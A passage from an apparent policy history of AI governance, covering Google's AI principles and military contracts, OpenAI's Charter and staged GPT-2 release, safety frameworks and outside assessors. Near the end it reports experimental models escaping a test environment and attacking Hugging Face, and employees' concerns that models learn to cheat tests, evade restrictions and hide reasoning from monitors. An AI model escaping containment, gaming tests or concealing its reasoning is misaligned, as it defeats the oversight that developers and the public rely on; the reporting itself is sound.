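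Most of the detailed wording left Google considerable discretion. For example, Google promised "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal". Someone refused a loan by a program could not tell from this whether they would get an explanation or an appeal.

The exclusions were firmer, because Google stated that it "will not design or deploy" AI in four areas. But each had a qualifier that limited its reach:

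| What Google would not pursue | Qualifier | What this might still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm | Google could proceed if it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks" | A dangerous product that Google thought useful enough |
| Weapons and other technologies that injure people | Causing or "directly" facilitating injury had to be the "principal purpose or implementation" | Software that sorts drone footage, which officers then use to choose targets |
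| Technologies for surveillance | The surveillance had to violate "internationally accepted norms" | Surveillance on which governments have no common norm |
| Technologies contrary to international law and human rights | The technology's "purpose" had to contravene "widely accepted principles" | A general tool that a customer uses to commit abuses |

The weapons exclusion may not have ruled out Maven itself. A program that labels vehicles in a video mainly saves analysts time. If an analyst checked the label and passed it to a commander, who then ordered a strike, Google could argue that its software facilitated the injury only indirectly. Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, wrote that the overarching intent of the contract was to save lives. Fortune (2018) complained that the exclusion did not make clear which weapons it covered. The employees' wording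 would have excluded Maven, since software built to help an army find its enemies is warfare technology in any ordinary sense.

Google needed some limit on the exclusion. Armies use email, maps and translation software, so a ban on everything useful in war would have covered most of Google's products. It also wanted to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. But "principal purpose" is a poor test for a general-purpose technology. Nobody builds a language model mainly to injure people, so under this test a company could sell one to an army for almost any use.

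When judging likely uses, Google also considered whether it was supplying a general tool or building something for a particular customer. In June 2020 employees asked it to stop selling technology to the police. The company answered that Gmail, its office software and its cloud platform would remain available to police departments (Fortune, 2020). A year later Google and Amazon jointly won a contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Google maintained that this work was "not directed at highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence (Fortune, 2024). Outsiders could not check this, because a cloud customer's activities are mostly private. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reports that in May 2024 about 200 of Google DeepMind's staff, around 5 per cent, asked the company to give up its military contracts.

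### Reviews inside the company

Google set up three levels of review in 2018. A central team that included social scientists, ethicists and human rights specialists assessed products and contracts first. Senior experts from across the company advised on difficult technical questions, and a council of senior executives decided the hardest cases, including those that affected several products. By December 2018 the company had completed more than 100 reviews, but it published few of the results.

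Several of Google's decisions under the principles had a commercial cost. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required security certifications. That December it announced that it would not yet sell a general facial recognition service. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to, because the system might repeat past discrimination by race or sex. Google had also blocked new features for reading people's emotions.

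None of the four exclusions clearly covered the loan program. The reviewers relied on the objective of avoiding unfair bias, so even loosely worded principles influenced some decisions. But the reviewers were Google employees, and executives had the final say. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics research team, left after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove her name from it. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. She did not run the product reviews, but other employees could reasonably conclude from her departure that criticising an important technology was risky.

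### A council that lasted nine days

On 26 March 2019 Google announced a group of outsiders to advise on the principles. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, named eight members, who would meet four times that year and discuss issues such as facial recognition. They included Joanna Bryson, who had argued against legal personality for robots, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and William Burns, a former American diplomat. Two other members drew protests: Dyan Gibbens, who ran a company that developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed legal protections for gay and transgender people.

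Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew on 30 March. By 1 April, 855 Google employees and 143 other people had signed a letter against James's appointment, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). The signatories pointed out that AI systems already misidentified some transgender people, and argued that the people most at risk from AI should be at the centre of decisions about it. Nearly 2,500 employees eventually signed. On 4 April Google ended the council, saying it could not function as intended "in the current environment".

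The council would have had little power even without the dispute over James. Google did not have to show the council any particular project, follow its advice or explain why it had ignored that advice. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group, argued that such a body must be able to refuse projects. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that four meetings a year could change how a product developed.

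Its mandate was also vague. The document Google (2019) issued with the announcement contained one paragraph on the council's purpose, followed by the members' biographies. Walker mentioned facial recognition and fairness, while *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) included whether Google should work on military applications among the concerns the council was to consider. Google had published no criteria for choosing members, and it had not made sure that members learned who their colleagues would be well before the public did.

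In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) defended the council. Google had told her it wanted members from varied backgrounds who had knowledge it lacked, and who would criticise it bluntly but also listen to each other. They were to spend a whole day of their first meeting looking for weaknesses in a draft policy on facial recognition. She stressed that the council was advisory and was never supposed to control Google. She believed that its closure would leave people less safe, including those on whose behalf critics had attacked it.

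Her defence works for a panel of critics, because a company looking for flaws in a draft can learn from people whom most of its staff dislike. But a body that decides which uses of AI are acceptable needs members whom the affected people trust. Google presented its council as a guide to responsible development, and MIT Technology Review (2019) described it as an independent body that would review the company's AI practices. Employees therefore judged the appointments as if the council would have real authority.

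### The charge of ethics washing

Critics had begun to call such efforts "ethics washing". In O'Brien and Lerman's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, Ben Wagner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business explained that the term describes companies that pretend to act ethically and use ethics "as a tool to reach an end, like avoiding regulation".

The charge is more convincing when it does not depend on anyone being insincere. Even if everyone who wrote Google's principles meant them, Google still interpreted them, kept most of the reviews private and could change the text whenever it liked. A company will probably keep such a promise when doing so costs little money, and is much more likely to abandon it when it costs a lot. Because of the promise, legislators may put off a law that would have applied in both cases, and the public may end up worse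 off than if the company had promised nothing.

The effect on legislation is hard to measure. Congress passed no general law on AI before 2018 or in the years after. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 despite dozens of corporate codes. But many of the policy documents that Ulnicane and colleagues studied recommended codes of ethics while warning against regulation, as one would expect if the charge were true.

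Companies and their defenders replied that developers know their own systems best. A developer knows what data it used to train a system and which tests the system failed, and it can act on this knowledge immediately. Google held back its facial recognition service within months of adopting its principles, though no federal law required it to. Bryson argued that technology companies must obey laws when they come but "can't just sit and wait" for them. She also told O'Brien and Lerman that companies worry about liability, which gives them a selfish reason to show that they took care. This reason is weaker when the people at risk cannot sue, such as villagers in places where a foreign army uses drones.

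Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the companies' efforts were a positive step but still unproven. Liz O'Sullivan, who had left another company over its work on Maven, suspected that firms set up powerless boards mainly for publicity. She wanted government regulation whatever the companies did. The developers' superior knowledge is a good reason to make them test their systems and report what they find, but a much weaker reason to let them decide alone what they may sell, because they also profit from the sales.

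### Microsoft asks for a law

Microsoft similarly argued against relying on its own restraint. In July 2018 its president, Brad Smith, asked the American government to regulate facial recognition, and in December he set out what a law should contain. Sellers would have to let independent researchers test their systems for accuracy and bias. A person would have to review any result before it led to a decision with serious consequences for someone, and businesses would have to post notices where they used the technology. Police could track a particular person through public places only with a court order or in an emergency that threatened someone's life or safety.

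Smith feared a race to the bottom. Suppose two companies can each win a police contract worth $10 million, and both think the system is not accurate enough for the job. If one refuses, it loses the $10 million, but the other can take the contract and the police will use a faulty system anyway. A law that applied to both companies would remove this problem. In 2019 Smith revealed that Microsoft had refused to supply facial recognition for the cars and body cameras of a Californian police force, because the software was likely to make officers stop women and people from minorities by mistake too often.

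Washington, Microsoft's home state, passed a law along these lines in March 2020. It required state and local agencies to publish reports on the facial recognition they used, and usually to get a warrant before tracking someone. The bill's sponsor was a state senator who also worked for Microsoft. The American Civil Liberties Union opposed the bill and asked for a moratorium instead. Its objection shows a weakness in Smith's proposal. A company that asks for regulation will probably suggest rules that it can comply with and that let it keep selling.

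Three months later, after a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general facial recognition software. Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police until a federal law was in place. Strong public pressure can therefore lead several competitors to change their policies at once. But Clearview AI, a much smaller company, continued to supply police forces, as one would expect from Smith's argument, and no federal law followed.

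### Google removes the exclusions

In February 2025 Google replaced its principles with a version that dropped the four exclusions, including those on weapons and surveillance, but still referred to international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, attributed the change partly to global competition over AI, in which they thought democracies should lead. The exclusions had lasted more than six years, during which the military market for AI had grown much larger.

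Google later agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reported that under the contract the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But legal experts told her that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, wrote that the company could not veto any use and had agreed to change its safety filters at the government's request.

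About 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and the number later reached around 1,000. Google did not give way this time. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's position, and that after 2018 the company had closed many of the internal mailing lists employees used to organise. The original promise had depended on employees Google needed to keep, and the company had less reason to honour it once they were easier to replace.

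Another researcher at Google DeepMind pointed out that nobody had specifically trained or evaluated the company's general models for surveillance or weapons. Defenders of self-regulation have this kind of knowledge in mind, but it did not prevent the deal.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any limits beyond the law. The law leaves gaps in both areas, since no treaty bans autonomous weapons, and agencies may buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI. Anthropic kept its restrictions, and in response the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk" early in 2026, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. According to Nolan, the Pentagon told the armed forces and all defence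 contractors to stop using the company's products within six months.

OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted the terms that Anthropic had refused. As in Smith's argument, Anthropic lost business and the customer went to its rivals. The refusal may still have had some effect. Customers and employees criticised OpenAI's contract so strongly that its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the published terms seemed to guarantee that the government would not use OpenAI's models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, but he found no such guarantee in Google's contract.

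Anthropic challenged two Pentagon designations in separate courts because the government had relied on a different law for each. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, a supply chain risk designation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

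This reasoning matters for every developer that sells to the American military. A company can enforce limits on how customers use its models only if it keeps some control over the models, for example through safety filters. Under the ruling, the government may treat that control as a reason to exclude the company. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

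## OpenAI's Charter and the staged release of GPT-2, 2018–2019

In April 2018 OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, promised in its Charter to stop competing with a safer rival that came close to building AGI. In 2019 it capped its investors' profits and released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it feared misuse. By 2026 OpenAI had removed the cap and left the promise out of its newest principles, but the leading laboratories routinely delayed or restricted their strongest models.

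### The Malicious Use report of February 2018

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked how people might deliberately use AI to harm others within about five years. The 26 authors, including Dafoe, Bryson and Yampolskiy, came from universities, think tanks, a digital rights group and OpenAI. Their report grew out of a workshop at Oxford a year earlier.

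"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) divided the dangers into three domains. Digital security covers attacks on computer systems and fraud against the people who use them. Physical security covers attacks with drones and other machines. Political security covers surveillance, propaganda and faked recordings. In each domain, AI could do work that had needed skilled people, so more attackers could strike more targets.

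The report made four main recommendations:

- policy-makers should work closely with technical researchers;
- AI researchers should consider misuse when choosing their work, and warn the people it might affect;
- the field should borrow methods from older ones with similar problems, such as computer security;
- more kinds of people should join the discussion.

Brundage and colleagues also questioned the custom of publishing AI research openly. Someone who finds a flaw in important software usually tells its maker and waits for a fix before announcing it. Brundage and colleagues suggested that AI researchers might similarly assess risks before publishing, share some results only with trusted organisations, or let customers use a system through a central service without seeing how it works. They offered these as ideas to study and stressed the benefits of openness. They also warned companies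 not to use the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy meant to protect their competitive position.

The comparison with software flaws is imperfect. A software maker can fix a flaw in weeks, and publishing it then does little harm. No similar fix exists for people's tendency to believe a well-written lie, so it is harder to know when a delay has been long enough.

### The Charter's promise to stop competing

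OpenAI made four commitments in its Charter. It would use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and avoid helping anyone concentrate power unduly. It would do the research needed to make AGI safe. It would stay at the cutting edge of AI, because it thought safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. It would also cooperate with other institutions, though it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns.

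The third commitment conflicts with the second. OpenAI feared a race in which nobody had time for safety precautions, but a laboratory that insists on staying at the front speeds up such a race. The Charter addressed this by committing OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Details would be agreed case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

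Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead of another, and proper safety tests would take a year. If the leader runs the tests, it falls six months behind, so it may skip them. If the second laboratory stops competing and lends the leader its staff, the leader can take the full year.

The promise depended almost entirely on OpenAI's own judgement. OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and how likely it was to succeed, even though experts' forecasts of AGI differed by decades. A company that wants to keep going can easily conclude that its rivals are careless, and if every laboratory thinks this of the others, none will step aside. In September 2026 Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors.

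The clause also had no outside enforcer. It was a public statement of intent, not a contract with another laboratory, and it named no court or panel to decide whether a rival had met the condition. A rival might refuse OpenAI's help. OpenAI's board could in theory have ordered the company to stop, but only if the directors were willing to give up the organisation's main work.

### The profit cap of 2019

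In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. It created OpenAI LP, a company that could take money from investors but remained under the original non-profit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would receive anything above that.

OpenAI's investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their money. Only a minority of the non-profit's directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with a safety-conscious organisation even if its investors received nothing, which made the Charter's promise a little more credible.

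In 2023 OpenAI described both the cap and the promise as ways to get its incentives right. An investor who has reached the cap gains nothing if the company earns another billion dollars by releasing a dangerous system. But very few investments return a hundredfold, and the cap did not reduce the incentive below that level. Like the pledges that researchers at Oxford were drafting, the cap was better suited to sharing enormous profits than to slowing a company down.

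The profit cap was also easy to change. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on an online forum, explains that OpenAI negotiated it separately with later investors, and that Altman said in 2021 it was down to "single digits". The press reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. If compounded, that increase would double a cap of 100 times in about four years and take it past 600 times in ten.

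In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days, with a largely new board. The directors had the legal authority to overrule the company's leadership, but they could not stop employees from leaving for Microsoft.

### Nine months of releases

GPT-2 was the first large test of withholding a model. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* described the model, which was trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. It could continue an opening sentence for several paragraphs. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it produced a reasonable passage about half the time. It sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

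OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news, impersonate others and send spam. It therefore withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code, but published the smallest version and a paper. It called this an experiment and said it was "not sure" that the decision was right.

The four versions of GPT-2 differed in their number of parameters, or weights, and larger versions generally wrote better. OpenAI at first slightly understated the parameter counts of the three smaller versions and later corrected them. In May it decided to release the versions one at a time and study the effects after each step.

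| Date in 2019 | Largest version available to the public | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four versions, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the risks, and a model agreement for sharing with researchers |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A better detector, and an updated report |

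Synced (2019) reported the final release on the day it happened.

During the staged release, OpenAI shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with four research partners: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) sets out the terms. Partners had to report every four weeks, could not use the model commercially, and had to submit any paper to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only for safety reasons.

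### What researchers measured during the delay

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell tested whether readers believed GPT-2's text. In their first experiment, the model continued a real *New York Times* story and a person chose the best results. According to OpenAI, 72 per cent of one group of readers found these articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *Times* articles.

Choosing outputs by hand makes a model look better than it is, so Kreps and McCain then automated the process and asked readers to score the text for clarity, accuracy and believability. The combined score was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. Readers often noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

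The largest version scored only 0.19 points higher than the 774-million-parameter version, and OpenAI gave this as a reason to publish it. The comparison was fair in November 2019 because the smaller version was already public. But a developer that compares each version only with the previous one could gradually arrive at releasing a model it would never have released in a single step.

Detectors fell short of the 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accuracy that OpenAI estimated a website would need. OpenAI's simple detector could tell text by the smallest version of GPT-2 from human writing 88 per cent of the time, but its accuracy fell to 74 per cent with the largest version. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. A better detector reached about 95 per cent.

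Even a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time can raise mostly false alarms if few of the posts it checks are machine-written. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day, 10,000 of them from a language model, and its detector is 95 per cent accurate on both kinds. It will catch 9,500 of the machine's posts but also flag 49,500 posts by people, so 84 per cent of its alarms will be false. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, about 9 per cent will be false. Short posts are harder to classify, because the detector became reliable only with passages of about 70 words or more.

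The Middlebury researchers found that further training could make GPT-2 produce consistent propaganda for several extremist ideologies. OpenAI monitored public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment, to see whether anyone was actually misusing the model. It found some discussion of misuse, which declined after the first wave of press coverage, but no clear case of it. Most of the people discussing it lacked the technical skill to carry it out.

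Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this method could not reveal what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, and they knew that several governments had experimented with such models. The lack of visible misuse is therefore good evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about everyone else. This evidence also dates from a period when the public had only the smaller versions of GPT-2.

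### The argument over withholding the model

Supporters of the delay thought researchers needed time to study the model and the public needed time to become more sceptical of what it read. They also wanted the field to practise caution while the consequences of mistakes were still small. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. It therefore rejected a popular comparison with Photoshop, which had not destroyed people's trust in photographs.

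Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, perhaps for publicity. Newspapers had quickly picked up the idea that the program was too dangerous to release. One early essay, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), made the case for publishing because few people had yet done so carefully, though its author remained undecided. Events have since supported the critics' view of the danger. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", but credits it with leading OpenAI to release its systems gradually and learn from their use.

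The fear could still have been reasonable in February 2019. OpenAI did not know how convincing the text would be or who would try to misuse it, and said so openly. Waiting unnecessarily would delay researchers by some months, but nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it. Collingridge's advice to prefer reversible decisions supports waiting in that situation.

Critics also complained that secrecy blocked science. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* called the decision the end of OpenAI's "love affair with open source". Researchers needed to run the model themselves to check OpenAI's claims, but most universities could not afford to train one of this size. OpenAI's dataset of sample text and its partnerships helped, but OpenAI chose the partners, and each agreement took a long time to negotiate. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that private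 sharing might disadvantage researchers without much computing power.

Some researchers also argued that publishing a model was the best defence against it. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar system, Grover, which was very good at detecting fake news that it had generated. If this held generally, people would need the generator to build a good detector. OpenAI's results partly contradicted this. Its best detector was based on a different kind of model, which did not generate text, and was more accurate than a detector of the same size based on GPT-2.

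The hardest objection to answer was that other people could replicate GPT-2. OpenAI acknowledged this from the start but thought the delay would limit how many did at first. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had studied at Brown University, published theirs that month, partly to show how feasible replication was.

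### What a delay can achieve when others can copy

Gokaslan and Cohen released their model more than two months before OpenAI released its largest version. After that, anyone could download a model of this kind, so OpenAI protected the public very little by withholding its own. OpenAI noted in November that others had released larger models since August, but it still finished its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

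The first six months of the delay were more useful. In that time, a competent team with tens of thousands of dollars of computing power could train a large model, but a person with no technical skill could not. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that staged release mainly affected attackers with low or moderate skills. Such a delay gives everyone else time to prepare for these attackers, and its value depends on how that time is used. In 2019 researchers learned a good deal about how people judge machine-written text, but they did not produce a detector that websites could rely on.

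The delay also influenced some competitors. The Grover team, Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 all held back larger models or released them cautiously. But this restraint was voluntary, and one group's refusal to join was enough to end it. OpenAI could not find out how far most attempts to copy GPT-2 had got, because laboratories kept unpublished work private.

The next year, OpenAI stopped publishing its largest models' parameters. From June 2020, it let customers use GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, through an online service. Brundage and colleagues had described this kind of central access, which lets a company cut off abusers as long as it has the only copy. A company can lose that control quickly. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer first offered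 it online. Leahy, who had kept his copy of GPT-2 to himself, helped found a group in 2020 that published open models in the style of GPT-3.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, choose who received early access to a model. Researchers could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the company would deny them early access next time. No such board exists, although the problem returned in 2026.

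### The Charter and the profit cap after 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as profit, and abolished the cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the board and received about 26 per cent of the shares. Under the 2019 structure it would have received all returns above the cap. It may therefore receive much less than it would have if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable, but it will gain something even if profits are ordinary.

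The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, negotiated conditions on OpenAI's recapitalization. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta announced concessions to ensure that charitable assets served their purpose and that OpenAI would prioritise safety. A committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model. These conditions are narrower than the Charter, but the attorneys general can take the company to court to enforce them.

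The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company had moved away from it. Willison (2026) found in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that OpenAI had removed safety from its official mission statement in 2024. Altman's principles of April 2026 omit the promise to assist a rival, as Euronews also noted. They say only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

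OpenAI dropped its promise to step aside just as it might have begun to matter. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 falls within the Charter's two-year limit, and Anthropic is one of the companies most likely to build it. Someone who accepted that forecast and thought Anthropic sufficiently careful could have asked OpenAI to consider stepping aside, though nobody outside OpenAI could have forced it to answer.

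### Safety frameworks and outside assessors

Release decisions now depend on written frameworks. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, the company tests new models for dangerous abilities. A "high" rating requires safeguards before release, and a "critical" one requires them during development too. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical abilities in cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By September it had concluded that Astra had reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

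This resembles the staged release of GPT-2, with two improvements: OpenAI had defined the danger beforehand, and it could restrict one ability while the public used the rest. But the company still wrote the framework, ran most of the tests and judged the results. Anthropic decided under its own framework that it did not need to pause if it followed its safeguards.

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside organisations test models before release to supplement its own evaluations, but their independence is limited. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol that June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. OpenAI's research partners in 2019 had more protection, because a clause let OpenAI refuse approval only for safety reasons.

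On 16 November 2026 OpenAI went further and announced four "embedded" assessors, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest training run of one kind. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

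Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to speak to staff, and none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview and can withhold information to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

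Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the access fell short of Altman's pledge. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that they may publicly explain the limits on their work, so readers will have some idea of what Apollo could not examine. The assessors can embarrass OpenAI into delaying a model, but the company and its foundation still make the decision.

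### Models that stay inside the laboratory

In 2019 OpenAI could make GPT-2 safe, for practical purposes, by keeping it on its own computers. The model produced text only when prompted, so the danger came from the people who might obtain it. The models of 2026 can act through other computers, and some have caused harm before release.

Experimental OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and California sued OpenAI in November. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and tests models, and that it missed signs of the escape in the weeks before. The case rests on state laws against public nuisance and unfair competition. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes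 After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI said that the state was singling it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards.

Developers also have good reasons to use models they do not sell. Anthropic disclosed in August that its staff relied heavily on an unreleased "Model 2" for programming and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company called it one of many exploratory models that it never meant to release. Such an unreleased model can still speed up the development of its successors, while the public and most outside researchers cannot examine it.

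On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their strongest internal models could be released safely. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two of their worries: that training that rewards models for passing tests can teach them to cheat and get around restrictions, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The sources were anonymous and outsiders cannot test the models, so the report is better evidence of what employees believe than of how dangerous the models are.

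Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to improve security. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI had already disclosed on 18 November that it had paused some training and delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

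A company that pauses alone has the same problem OpenAI had with GPT-2, because its rivals can continue. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that the largest developers agree in advance on a capability level beyond which none would proceed without further safety guarantees. Unlike the Charter's promise, this agreement would not require any company to decide that a rival deserved to win. The developers have not yet agreed to it.

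## The EU ethics guidelines and the OECD principles of 2019

By April 2019, organisations had published at least 84 sets of principles or guidelines for ethical AI, including OpenAI's Charter. Much of the advice in them was vague. That month, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its own guidelines. In May, the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, agreed on the first intergovernmental AI principles. Neither text was binding, but much of the content of the EU's AI Act later came from the European guidelines.

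### Eleven principles in 84 documents

Three researchers at ETH Zurich, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, collected the 84 documents for *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). No database of such texts existed, so they followed links from four web pages that listed them, searched Google for six phrases such as "AI principles", and checked the references in everything they found. They kept looking for more until 23 April 2019. Of the 84, 88 per cent had appeared after 2016. The collection included the Asilomar principles, Google's principles, the White House report of 2016 and the European Parliament's resolution on robots.

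One researcher labelled the relevant passages, and two then grouped the 1,180 labels that concerned ethics into eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Doing good, freedom, trust, sustainability, dignity and solidarity each appeared in fewer than half.

These counts make the agreement look greater than it was. A document counted towards transparency if it contained any of eight related ideas, such as disclosure or explainability. A call for companies to publish their source code could therefore count the same as a call for chatbots to tell users that they were machines. Data protection authorities and non-profits mostly proposed audits, whereas companies preferred technical solutions. Companies also wrote about fairness and bias much more often than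 about discrimination, which is usually what the law forbids. The documents also differed on who should benefit from AI, from a company's customers to "all sentient creatures".

Some of the principles also conflict. A developer can often reduce bias by collecting more data about groups that are missing from its records, but people in those groups may want to keep their data private. Jobin and colleagues found no clear guidance on which principle should prevail in such cases, or on who should enforce the principles, so a government that adopted the most popular ones would still have had to decide both.

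The United States and Britain accounted for 34 of the documents. No African or South American country had issued one of its own. The collection contained nothing from China, partly because the researchers included only texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek.

### The expert group's seven requirements

The Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. Of its 52 members, 23 came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, and three more from industry associations, according to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*. Only four were experts in ethics, and ten represented organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, complained that the group had no academic expert on data protection.

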